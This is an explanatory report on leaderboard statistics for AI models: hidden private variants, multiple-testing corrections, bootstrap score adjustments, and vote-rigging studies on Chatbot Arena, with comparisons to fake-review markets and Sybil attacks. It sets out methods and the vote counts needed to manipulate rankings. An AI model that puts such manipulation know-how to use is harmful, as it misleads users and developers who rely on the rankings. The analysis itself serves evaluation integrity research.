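Suppose the closed model scores 1298 through bad luck, while the open-weight model scores 1307. If the company truthfully ranks the closed model first, the correction lowers the open-weight model to 1298, which may drop it from first place in its category. If the company ranks the open-weight model first, both keep their original scores. Misreporting protects the model that can win, and the company loses little if it lowers the closed model's score in other cases.

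The false ranking can mislead readers permanently. If the closed model's true score is 1310 and the open-weight model's is 1305, the leaderboard will still list the closed model at 1305 after millions of votes. Hays and colleagues prove that the benefit from misreporting vanishes as votes accumulate, but they point out that this is also when luck matters least and the mechanism is least needed.

One solution is to apply the correction separately within each leaderboard. The closed model does not appear on the open-weight board, so it could no longer pull the other model down. Hays and colleagues prove that honest ranking is then the best strategy with any number of votes, as long as the provider enters each model once. But the same two models could appear in a different order on different boards, which might confuse readers.

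Another variant overrides the provider's ranking when the votes are clear enough. It applies the correction only between models whose confidence intervals overlap, so with unlimited votes the order would be right whatever the providers reported. To keep the guarantee against copying, however, the intervals must hold for the whole board at once. For 427 models and an overall error rate of 5%, they would extend about five standard errors either way instead of the usual two. Two models with 3,000 battles each would need to be more than 60 points apart before the platform could ignore their provider's ranking. That is more than the gap between first and twentieth place in November 2026, so a false or mistaken ranking near the top could stand for a long time.

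The most practical weakness of the mechanism is that it assumes all the models and rankings arrive before the votes, whereas companies add models to Arena throughout the year. A provider could enter one copy and, if its score was disappointing, enter another ranked above it. Each copy has a 16% chance of scoring at least one standard error too high, so a provider that waited for such a score would need about six copies on average. With 3,000 battles each, the successful copy would start almost 10 points too high, about as much as the best of ten private variants. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work. A platform could limit how often a provider may place a new model above its existing ones, but this would also delay models that are better.

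## Statistical corrections when the number of attempts is hidden

Submission rules work only if the platform adopts them. A reader who sees a company announce a 15-point lead usually doesn't know how many variants the company tested, and has to judge the lead from the published scores and margins of error.

Suppose the leader and its rival have each played 3,000 battles, so that the difference between their scores has a standard error of 9 points. If the two models were equally good, the first would lead by 14.8 points or more only 5% of the time. A lead of 15 points therefore just passes a one-sided 5% test.

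That test assumes a single attempt. If the company had tried 27 variants, all exactly as good as the rival, the chance of at least one leading by 14.8 points or more would be about 38%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of attempts. With 27 attempts, the threshold for each falls from 5% to 0.19%, which requires a lead of 2.90 standard errors, or 26 points. The correction works because the chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the separate chances, and 27 × 0.19% is about 5%.

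This reasoning holds however the attempts are related, so the correction is too strict when chance affects the variants' results in the same way. At the extreme, 27 variants whose scores always rose and fell together would amount to a single attempt, and a lead of 14.8 points would be enough. In an arena, the variants' own scores vary independently, but the company compares them all with the same rival. If that rival's score is low by chance, all 27 leads grow. Allowing for this lowers the threshold slightly, from 26 points to 24.5. At the top of the November 2026 leaderboard, 24.5 points covered about a dozen places.

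The Bonferroni correction requires the number of attempts, which only the company and Arena know. The threshold is 21 points for five attempts and 30 for a hundred, so readers cannot tell whether a 23-point lead passes.

### One threshold for everyone

In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, McCloskey and Michaillat (2020) looked for a significance threshold that can be set without knowing the number of attempts. They considered scientists who repeat an experiment until it gives a significant result and then report only that result. They argue that correcting for a typical number of attempts fails because scientists can respond to the stricter standard by making more attempts. In their model, a researcher keeps collecting new samples until one passes the test or a deadline ends the project. They set the threshold high enough that, even with this response, false findings occur at the intended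 rate.

Using evidence on how often medical and social science studies are completed, they found that the right threshold is roughly the ordinary threshold for a fifth of the error rate. A one-sided 5% test then requires 2.31 standard errors (21 points in the example) instead of 1.65.

The figure implies about five attempts per finding, which may suit laboratories where each attempt takes months. An AI company can test far more variants before a release. If it tested 27 variants that were all only as good as the rival, at least one would clear the 21-point threshold about 13% of the time. Designing a threshold for arenas would require data on how many tests companies run without disclosing them, which only the companies and the platform have.

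### How many hidden attempts a lead could survive

Another approach leaves the number of hidden attempts unknown and calculates how large it would have to be to undermine the result. Rosenthal's *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979) introduced this idea for scientific literature. It describes an extreme case in which journals print the 5% of studies that succeeded by chance while the other 95% sit in file drawers. Rosenthal calculated how many unpublished studies with an average result of zero would make a published finding insignificant. For example, the combined result of ten studies that each found an effect of 1.5 standard errors would stay significant with up to 73 such studies added.

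Statisticians later objected that if researchers withhold their worst results, the hidden studies would average less than zero rather than zero, so fewer of them would be enough to overturn the finding.

Yang and Chen apply Rosenthal's question to leaderboards and avoid this flaw by treating the published model as the best of k variants from the start. They consider the case in which luck has the most room to mislead, where every variant is exactly as good as the rival. Let z be the lead in standard errors and r the correlation between two variants' leads. The chance that the best of the k leads exceeds z is then

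P(best lead > z) = average over H of [1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))^k]

H is a standard normal draw representing the luck all the leads share, such as a bad run by the rival. Φ(x) is again the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. For any given value of H, the rest of each variant's luck is independent, so the chance that all k leads stay below z is the chance that one lead does, raised to the power k. Subtracting this from one gives the chance that at least one lead exceeds z, and averaging over H accounts for the shared luck.

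The correlation between leads depends on two others. If ρ_w is the correlation between the scores of two variants and ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's, then

r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b))

When variants always score alike, r is 1 and the number of attempts makes no difference. When all the scores are independent, as they roughly are in an arena, r is 0.5.

The reader can find the maximum number of variants for a given lead by taking the largest k that keeps the probability at or below 5%. With the arena value of r and a standard error of 9 points, a 15-point lead meets this threshold only if the company tried one variant. A 20-point lead meets it with up to four variants, and a 25-point lead with up to about 33. The limit rises steeply because each extra variant adds less to the best score than the one before. The method doesn't estimate how many variants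 the company tried, but a reader who has heard of 27 tests can accept the 25-point lead and should doubt the 20-point one.

### How alike the variants are

Variants of the same model share many of their mistakes on a fixed exam, so the correlation between them is not zero, and its value is unknown. Yang and Chen therefore report a curve instead of a single number, showing how many hidden variants a lead could survive at each assumed correlation. The next table gives their thresholds for 27 variants when ρ_b is 0.5, about the average they measured between models from different providers.

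| Assumed correlation between variants | Independent attempts with the same threshold | Lead required, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 18.5 | 2.77 |
| 0.56 | 14.0 | 2.68 |
| 0.71 | 9.2 | 2.54 |
| 0.86 | 4.8 | 2.31 |

Over this range, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. The assumed correlation has to be the lowest between any two variants, not the average, because a family of near-duplicates with one unusual member can have a high average even though the unusual member gives the company a separate chance at a lucky score.

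The correlation between versions of a model is hard to measure because it depends on how their test scores are combined. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, and tested them on 14,042 questions from MMLU and 1,319 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Across all the questions together, the correlation between versions was about 0.90. But leaderboards of this kind usually average the scores of the separate tests, giving a short test as much weight as a long one. GSM8K, the shorter and much noisier test, accounted for 91% of the random variation in the average. The versions agreed far less on GSM8K problems, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46.

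Using a correlation of 0.90 instead of 0.46 would lower the threshold from more than 2.7 standard errors to 2.2. But 0.46 depends on the assumption that a new edition of the exam would contain new questions on the same subjects. If the 57 subjects in MMLU could change as well, the correlation rises to 0.92.

The correlation also depends on the training method. In the five families that Yang and Chen built by ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the median correlation between average scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. In a family trained on preferences between pairs of answers, it was 0.81. Outsiders can't check which kind of family a company's published model came from, so on a fixed exam the curve only shows what follows from each assumed correlation. Arena readers avoid this uncertainty, but they have to require a larger lead than they would for closely related models on an exam.

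### What an audit of published leads found

Yang and Chen applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models on six fixed benchmarks. They examined 394 leads, each between neighbouring models from different providers. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Only three leads passed an uncorrected 5% test, which assumes that every provider made a single attempt.

Neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to have close scores, so the audit provides little evidence about broader claims, such as that a model belongs in the top ten. It shows that hidden attempts are a secondary problem when comparing adjacent ranks, because ordinary noise already makes most of those comparisons meaningless. Correcting for hidden attempts matters for the few leads large enough to look convincing.

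The first-place model led by 2.61 standard errors. That lead would remain significant for up to 11 hidden variants under a Bonferroni correction, and for up to 13 to 17 under the curve, depending on the correlation. With 27 variants, it would remain significant only if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for errors in the other estimates. The highest minimum pairwise correlation that Yang and Chen found in a public family on the same leaderboard was 0.79. A reader could reasonably accept the claim if the provider had tried five variants but reject it if the provider had tried twenty.

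They also illustrated the method on the public set of Chatbot Arena battles mentioned earlier. Most gaps between neighbours near the top were between 0.04 and 1.4 standard errors, too small to pass even an uncorrected test. Two were larger:

- The gap between first and second place was 2.47 standard errors, enough to survive about ten hidden variants but not 27. Both models came from the same provider, one a preview and the other a production version, so the gap has no bearing on which company was ahead.
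- A gap lower down, of 3.9 standard errors, survived every correction.

The experimental version of Llama 4 ranked in the top ten, with a lead of 1.0 standard errors. That lead would be unconvincing even if Meta had tested no other variant.

The guarantee holds however a company chooses from a fixed set of variants, but not if the company uses the results of one test to design the next variant, which is a natural way to use private testing. A company that learned from its first ten results could find a better model than the formula allows for, or one better fitted to the quirks of the test.

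### Errors outside the margin

All these thresholds are multiples of the standard error, so they are too low if the standard error is underestimated. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines evaluations in which language models act as judges. The usual standard error accounts for the limited number of test items but not for the choice of judge or the wording of its instructions. Adding items shrinks the stated margin of error without reducing the error from these choices, so the margin becomes more misleading as the test grows. In Messing's two examples, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected one.

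Messing also used Chatbot Arena data to estimate how far a developer could raise its score by exploiting such errors. Averaging over more judges and prompts reduced the possible gain by about 43%. Yang and Chen report that the gain for the best of 27 variants fell from 56 Elo points to 32.

Those numbers apply to automated judging, not to votes from people. But Arena's margins of error also omit a source of uncertainty, because they account for the number of votes but not for changes in who votes or what they ask. If such changes raised the true standard error of a lead from 9 points to 12, the threshold for 27 variants would rise from 24.5 points to 33.

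### Correcting the winner's score

Thresholds help a reader decide whether to believe a lead, but they do not say what the winner's score should have been. Xu and colleagues estimate the correction from the leaderboard's own data, using a form of the bootstrap, a method that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. For SWE-bench Verified, it works as follows:

- Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
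- Subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks. The difference shows how much luck helped it win this round.
- Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
- Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck has less effect on a test with more tasks.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, as many as the benchmark contains. This works poorly when models are close, because it treats small gaps on the original leaderboard as real, so a model that was slightly lucky there wins too often in the resamples. Drawing fewer tasks adds enough noise to outweigh these gaps. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's raw score was 1.41 percentage points too high on average. The ordinary bootstrap left an error of 0.46 points, and drawing fewer tasks left 0.21.

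On the real leaderboard, this procedure produced the 0.9-point correction mentioned earlier. The two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the rounds, and the third-placed model in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also give each model an interval containing at least 80% of its ranks across the rounds, and group models into a tier when their intervals share at least one rank. The top tier on SWE-bench Verified contains 13 of the 173 models.

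The score correction is more dependable than the size of the top tier. When Xu and colleagues let tasks from the same software project vary together, the correction for first place hardly changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 models to 4. When they used intervals that contained 99% of the ranks instead of 80%, the tier grew to 29 models.

When checked against held-out data in the split-half retests described earlier, the correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. However, it can overcorrect when one model is far ahead. In an example with two models 10 points apart, the winner's score was less than 0.01 points too high, but the correction subtracted 0.18.

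This procedure corrects for competition among the models on the board, not among hidden ones. If a company tests 27 equally good systems and submits only the one that scored highest by luck, the other 26 never appear in the rounds. Their absence can make the correction smaller, because a very lucky winner looks clearly better than the published models and so wins most rounds. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases their method does not correct.

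The method would also need a separate justification for use on an arena, because its proof assumes a fixed test where every model attempts every task and a model's score is its average over those tasks. In an arena, each prompt goes to only two models, some models have many more votes than others, and every score depends on the joint Bradley-Terry fit. An analyst could draw battles instead of tasks and refit the scores each time, but the existing proof would not cover the result. Comparing the corrected scores with votes collected later would show whether the adapted method works.

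### Releasing a score only for a clear improvement

Both approaches so far adjust results after publication. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) instead limit what competitors can learn from each submission. Their method is for contests such as those on Kaggle, where teams predict hidden answers and can submit many times. The Ladder keeps each team's best score. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the team learns only that it did not clearly improve. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) justifies this by what it calls the leaderboard principle, that researchers care only whether they have beaten the previous best.

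Exact scores make an ordinary contest easy to exploit. A team can submit random sets of yes-or-no answers, keep each set that scores above 50%, reverse each set that scores below, and combine them by majority vote. Each resulting set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, so combining many of them produces a much higher score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) simulated this attack on a test with 1,000 answers, and the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

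The Ladder blocks the attack because most submissions reveal nothing. A team's published score changes only when it rises by at least the margin, and it can't exceed 100%, so a margin of one percentage point allows at most about 100 updates, however many times the team submits. With k submissions and n test answers, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the published best score grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n, up to a constant factor. Under Kaggle's usual system, it can grow as fast as √(k/n). The Ladder also does little harm to honest teams. When Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, it changed only a few places in the top ten.

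The version with one record per team relies on each team having a single account. Zheng proves that the limit on the error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts. A team that opened a new account for every submission would receive every score, so the Ladder would give no protection. Blum and Hardt also describe a stricter version that keeps a record for each rank instead of each team, which avoids this weakness.

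The majority-vote attack does not work on a live arena, because each variant plays new battles on new prompts and there are no hidden answers to extract. Scores are inflated mainly because the best-scoring variant was partly lucky, and the Ladder reduces this only slightly. Blum and Hardt prove that no method that scores k submissions on the same n examples can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log(k)/n). The selection bias from picking the best of many variants has the same form. Suppose Arena applied the Ladder to 27 equally good variants with 3,000 battles each and a margin of 9 points. Ignoring the Ladder's rounding, the last published score would still be about 10 points too high on average, compared with 13 if the provider saw every score.

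The Ladder would be more useful for limiting feedback during private testing. A provider could no longer use small score differences to decide what to try next, which is the kind of search that Yang and Chen's guarantee excludes. But it would often not learn of a real improvement of five points, so private tests would be much less helpful for finding the model that users like best. The provider would still receive the prompts sent to its variants and could evaluate the answers itself.

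### Choosing between the methods

The methods require different information, and none covers every source of error.

| Method | What the user must know | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | The number of attempts | Shared luck between attempts, so it demands too large a lead |
| McCloskey and Michaillat's threshold | How easily people can make another attempt | Companies that make far more attempts than researchers do |
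| Yang and Chen's curve | The lowest correlation between hidden variants | The real number of attempts, and variants designed from earlier results |
| Xu and colleagues' bootstrap | Every listed model's result on every task | Variants that never reached the board |
| The Ladder | Which submissions come from the same competitor | Luck in the scores it releases |

The curve is the most practical of these methods for someone outside an arena platform. It needs only the two scores and their margins, because the correlation between variants is close to zero. An outsider still has to guess how many variants a company tried.

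Arena runs the private tests, so it knows how many variants each provider tested. It could use that number to calculate and publish the lead each new model needs over a given rival, without naming the variants or publishing their scores. A model chosen from 27 variants would need a lead of 24.5 points, compared with 14.8 for a model that was the only one tested. Fresh votes would eventually make the adjustment unnecessary, but few have arrived when companies announce their ranks in the first days after a release.

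## Adding favourable votes

The corrections for hidden attempts account for luck but assume that every vote is honest. False votes can distort a score without any luck, because they shift the average that the fit estimates. They also make the distorted score look more certain, because the published margin of error shrinks with every vote counted, honest or not.

### How far one vote moves a score

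When a model receives one more vote, the Bradley-Terry fit changes its strength by roughly

(result − expected result) / information

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the chance of winning calculated from the current scores. The information is the same sum of p(1 − p) that determines the margin of error. Oyarhoseini and colleagues use a fuller version of this formula that gives the change in every model's strength at once.

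A model with 3,000 battles against equal opponents has 750 units of information, so one more win over an equal opponent raises its score by 0.12 points. A win over a weak opponent that it should beat 90% of the time raises it by only 0.02 points, but a loss to that opponent lowers it by 0.21. A few surprising results can therefore outweigh many expected ones.

| Battles already played | Extra wins over equal opponents needed to gain 10 points |
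|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 89 |
| 20,000 | 593 |
| 80,000 | 2,370 |

For a model with 3,000 battles, 89 false votes raise its score about as much as choosing the best of ten equally good private variants. This gain also shrinks as honest votes arrive. After 12,000 battles, the same 89 votes add only 2.6 points, so an attacker would have to keep adding false votes to maintain the original gain.

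### Votes between two other models

A model can also rise in rank without taking part in any battles if a rival above it loses to other models. If the rival has 3,000 battles and is five points ahead, about 44 extra losses spread over other opponents would erase that lead.

The model's score can change too, because it depends on the estimated strength of its opponents. If an opponent's estimated strength rises, the same past results against that opponent imply a higher score for the model. To a close approximation, a model's estimated strength changes by the average of its opponents' changes, weighted by the information from its battles with each opponent.

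Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, argue informally that any vote between two models changes the score of a third. This is usually true, but there are exceptions. A vote for A over B raises A and lowers B, and these effects cancel for a third model that is equally matched with both and has met them equally often. On an evenly sampled leaderboard, most of the benefit to the favoured model probably comes from pushing down the rivals just above it.

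False votes in battles between other models can raise a favoured model's rank by enough to matter. In one simulation, Min and colleagues added 20,000 false votes, all in battles without the favoured model, and it still rose five or six places on average.

### Simulations of the board as it stood in 2024

To vote for a particular model, an attacker must know which of the anonymous answers came from it. Several research groups have found that software can often recognise a model from its answers, and *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same for image models.

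Two groups used this finding to estimate how many false votes would change the ranking on Chatbot Arena. Both worked offline with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, so neither affected the live leaderboard.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the Arena team and simulated a voter who recognises the favoured model 95% of the time, votes for it whenever it seems to appear, and otherwise abstains. Some of their estimates follow.

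| Model | Change in rank | Votes | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker needs far more battles than votes because they can cast a favourable vote only when the target model appears. With 129 models drawn evenly, each appears in about one battle in 65. The 477,322 people in the voting record cast 3.5 votes each on average, so 45,000 battles would match the activity of about 13,000 ordinary users.

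Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that attacking a platform with no defences would cost at most $440. This covers collecting enough sample answers to recognise models, but assumes that accounts and votes are free. If each battle cost even one cent, the 45,000 battles needed to reach first place would add $450. The live site already had bot detection and other protections, so $440 was never a realistic price for manipulating it.

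Min and colleagues put the number of models on the platform at more than 190, so any given model would appear in only about 1% of new battles. To avoid wasting the rest, their simulated voter votes in every battle, choosing whichever result most helps the favoured model against the one ranked directly above it.

With 20,000 battles, this raised the favoured models by an average of 10 places, compared with five for a voter who acted only when the favoured model appeared. With 50,000 battles, the gains were 22 and 13 places. These models started at about 92nd place, where a small gain in score can move a model up several places.

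The paper's abstract mentions improvements from only "hundreds" of new votes, but the smallest number in its table of average results is 5,000. Those votes raised a model five places, or one place per 1,000 votes or so. A few hundred votes could still be enough for a model that is only just behind its neighbour.

These results also assume that the voter always knows which models are answering and that nobody else is voting. Min and colleagues relaxed the assumptions one at a time:

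- When the voter could not identify the models in half the battles, the average gain from 20,000 votes fell from 10 places to between four and six.
- When other users cast 100,000 ordinary votes during the same period, the gain was still eight to 10 places.

They also ran a test that combined several realistic limits, on a small board of 25 models and about 23,000 votes. A voter who could see only the public scores raised the target model by about three places on average, and one with the full voting history raised it by about five. But models on that board averaged fewer than 2,000 battles each, compared with about 26,000 in the full record, so each false vote had much more effect than it would have had on the real site.

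### The larger Arena of 2026

No one has published a test on the full 2026 board. The closest study, *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026), simulated false voting on about 140,000 Arena battles released in July 2025. Its improved method of recognising models reduced the number of battles needed by about 19% compared with earlier methods. Voting against rivals as well as for the favoured model reduced it by about 70%. These results show that an attack can need fewer battles than older estimates suggested, but 140,000 battles is less than 2% of the November 2026 total, so they do not show how many votes an attack on the live board would need.

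The size of the board makes some attacks harder. With 427 models drawn evenly, any one of them would appear in one battle in 214, so a voter would wait 3.3 times as long for it as with 129 models. The average model also has about 43,000 battles instead of 26,000, so moving its score by a given amount takes 1.7 times as many votes. Together, these changes mean that a voter who acts only when the favoured model appears needs about 5.5 times as many battles.

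Established models benefit most from this protection. A model newly listed with 1,000 battles would gain 10 points from just 30 extra wins, however many votes the rest of the board had. If Arena sampled all models evenly, an attacker would need about 6,400 battles to encounter the model 30 times. But Arena shows some new models much more often, and if the model appeared in 10% of battles, the attacker would need only 300.

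Scores on the larger board are also closer together, so a 10-point gain near the top moves a model up about five places. The larger board's scores are therefore harder to distort, but its rankings may not be.

### Adding, removing and reversing votes

Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested how little the data would have to change to give a different winner. They searched several sets of votes for the most influential changes, allowing changes equal to at most 5% of the votes. They then refitted the scores and checked whether the top model had changed.

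| Set of votes | Size | Added | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | None found | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | None found | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | None found | 92 | 46 |

Reversing took the fewest changes because it removes a result and adds the opposite one in a single step. In the first set, adding nine battles was enough even when the higher-rated model won every one, provided that the researchers chose the pairs. A platform's choice of which models to match can therefore change a close ranking even if every vote is honest.

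The last three boards' apparent resistance to added votes is hard to reconcile with the other columns. Reversing 25 votes in Vision Arena removes 25 results and adds 25. If that changes the leader, it is hard to see why adding as many as 1,492 well-chosen votes would not.

The likely explanation is that the search ran out of votes to add. Oyarhoseini and colleagues describe the possible additions as a list of model pairs, with one or two results for each, and their procedure seems to use each entry once. MT-Bench has only six models, which make 15 pairs and at most 30 entries, while the Chatbot Arena set has 64 models and 2,016 pairs. A real group of voters could repeat the same vote many times, so the result is weak evidence that these boards would resist false votes.

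The removal counts are not true minimums either. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, had already found that removing only two of the same 57,477 votes changed the leader. For WebDev Arena, 18 removals were enough, instead of 179. Both groups used approximate searches and then refitted the scores, so the changes they found do work, but a smaller set may exist.

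Surprising results can count heavily. In both of these votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Removing those votes moved it from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Two such losses would lower the score of a model with an average number of battles in this set by less than one point, so the leaders were practically tied. They were also versions of the same OpenAI model, and few users would have been misled by seeing them in the wrong order.

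Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which a lower-ranked model had to overtake the one above it by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. In the Chatbot Arena set, moving the 23rd-placed model above the 22nd took 26 added votes instead of two. Those 26 votes are still only 0.05% of the total, so confidence intervals give some protection against small changes but cannot rule out distortion by carefully chosen votes.

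### A fragile ranking and a practical attack

A ranking is fragile if a small change in the data would alter it, but an outsider may not be able to make that change. Huang, Shen and colleagues point out that their test concerns the analysis of votes already collected and does not assume that anyone acted in bad faith.

The nine additions in the Chatbot Arena set required three advantages that an ordinary visitor lacks:

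- **The voting record.** The researchers used all the existing votes to calculate how much each possible addition would change the scores.
- **The choice of models.** They decided which two models would meet, whereas the site draws the pair. With even sampling, a visitor would wait about 2,000 battles on average for a particular pair from 64 models, and about 91,000 on the November 2026 board.
- **The models' names.** They knew which model had won each battle, whereas a visitor has to guess.

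The larger voting record explains part of the difference between nine votes and the 696 that Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated for reaching first place, since nine votes out of 57,477 are equivalent to about 260 out of 1.7 million. The gap between the leading models also differed between the two datasets. An attacker needs 45,000 battles to cast the 696 votes because they have to wait for the right model to appear.

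In another experiment, Oyarhoseini and colleagues simulated a voter's position more closely by presenting pairs of models one at a time and letting the voter only accept or skip each pair. Moving a model into or out of a chosen group at the top took about 74 actions on average across seven datasets, including two from sports, compared with about 92 for Min and colleagues' approach. The simulated voter still knew every model's name and could refit the scores after each vote, so a real voter would probably need more actions.

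Careless votes affect a leaderboard much less than deliberately chosen ones. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues made 30 random changes to the Chatbot Arena set, the ranking barely changed. Even 30 carefully chosen reversals changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models. Random votes can matter when there are many more of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of all votes with random votes moved two models by up to five places.

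The handful of votes in the fragility studies is therefore a poor estimate of what an attack would take. For an established model near the top, simulations of the live board suggest an attack would need hundreds or thousands of effective votes and tens of thousands of battles. One person voting by hand could not manage that, but an organised group or automated accounts could if the platform failed to stop them. The fragility studies are better evidence about honest rankings, where the order of two nearly tied models can depend on a couple of unusual votes.

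### Whether anyone has done it

No campaign of false votes on a model leaderboard has been publicly confirmed. Chatbot Arena said in a statement included in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' January 2025 paper that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its ranking. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have cast automated votes there and profited from bets on the outcome. The platform replied that it had protections against such votes, and no public voting record shows whether the user's claim is true.

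Betting markets on Arena's rankings provide a motive to add favourable votes. Mousterou (2025) described one on Polymarket in January 2025, and Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* notes that false activity only has to last until the bet is settled. A few points on the right day could be enough for a bettor, even if the platform found and removed the votes a week later.

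The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Outsiders cannot see which accounts cast which votes on the current board. A small campaign for a model that was already rising would look much like ordinary enthusiasm.

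## Defences against mass voting from false identities

Researchers have measured fake positive reviews posted in bulk on travel sites and in online shops for more than a decade. Their studies indicate who would buy false votes on a model leaderboard, how much effect the votes might have and how quickly a platform has to react.

### Bulk praise on travel sites and in shops

Fake reviews imitate real ones, which makes them hard to count. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, avoided this problem by comparing two travel sites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. For each of 2,931 hotels, they compared the shares of very good and very bad reviews on the two sites, then checked whether the gap was wider where someone had more to gain from faking.

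The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor, including 37 with five stars and 30 with one or two stars. An independent hotel with a small owner had an estimated seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. Hotels also seem to have posted fake negative reviews of their neighbours. A hotel next door to a small owner's independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel.

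The evidence for attacks is stronger than the evidence for self-praise. Controlling for features such as a hotel's age and class halved the estimates for self-praise but did little to weaken the estimates for attacks. Differences in taste could also explain the apparent self-praise, since TripAdvisor's visitors may simply like independent hotels more than Expedia's customers do. It is harder to see why visitors to one site would dislike a hotel because of who owns the building next door.

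Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, studied the restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious, about 16% of the total. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious reviews when they had few reviews overall or had recently received bad ones. Chains were less likely to have them, and restaurants facing more competition received more unfavourable suspicious reviews. A filter flags some genuine reviews and misses some fake ones, but data on businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting supported the main findings.

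The most direct evidence comes from *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022), a study of sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Research assistants identified about 1,500 Amazon products through these groups between October 2019 and June 2020. According to another version of the study, in He's dissertation, *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023), a reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review and receives a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also offered a cash payment, averaging $6.24.

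Most of these products were neither new nor badly rated. They had a median of 45 reviews and an average rating of 4.4 stars, slightly above their competitors' 4.2. After recruitment began, several things changed:

- The average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then fell back within two to four weeks.
- The number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and stayed high for more than a month.
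- Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20.

Many sellers cut prices or bought advertising at the same time, so the rise in sales could have had other causes. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion in March 2020. Products whose sellers had started recruiting around that date gained almost no extra reviews. Compared with them, the other products' sales rank fell by 31% (a lower number means more sales).

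The benefit ended soon after the recruiting stopped. Sales fell and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, which suggests that most sellers who bought fake reviews had poor products.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, compared with 23% for competitors. But the median deletion came 53 days after the review appeared, and half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. Removing false votes this slowly would do little to protect a leaderboard, because a company can announce its rank, or a bettor can collect winnings, within days. Holding back votes from new accounts until the platform has checked them would work better, although new models' first scores would take longer to arrive.

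He also explains why Amazon sellers rarely attack each other. A seller who wants to post a bad review of a rival's product has to buy it at full price, and any sales the rival loses are spread among many competitors. An arena is more like TripAdvisor, where posting is free and the nearest rival is easy to identify. A false vote in an arena takes the same effort whether it helps a model or hurts a rival.

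### One party with many accounts

Expedia made each fake review expensive by requiring a paid booking. Without some such cost or check, one person can open any number of accounts and vote with all of them. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after Douceur's 2002 paper about networks of computers that rely on one another without a central operator. *The Sybil Attack* showed that such a network can rule out false identities only under extreme and unrealistic assumptions, such as every participant having equal resources.

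The proof does not apply directly to an arena, because a company runs the site and can decide whose votes to count. The company still has to find out which accounts belong to the same person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate false identities completely, but notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person receives only one certificate. Passport checks would come close to ensuring this but would drive away most casual visitors. Practical defences therefore accept that some false accounts will get through and try to make them harder to create or limit what they can do.

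### Logins and limits per account

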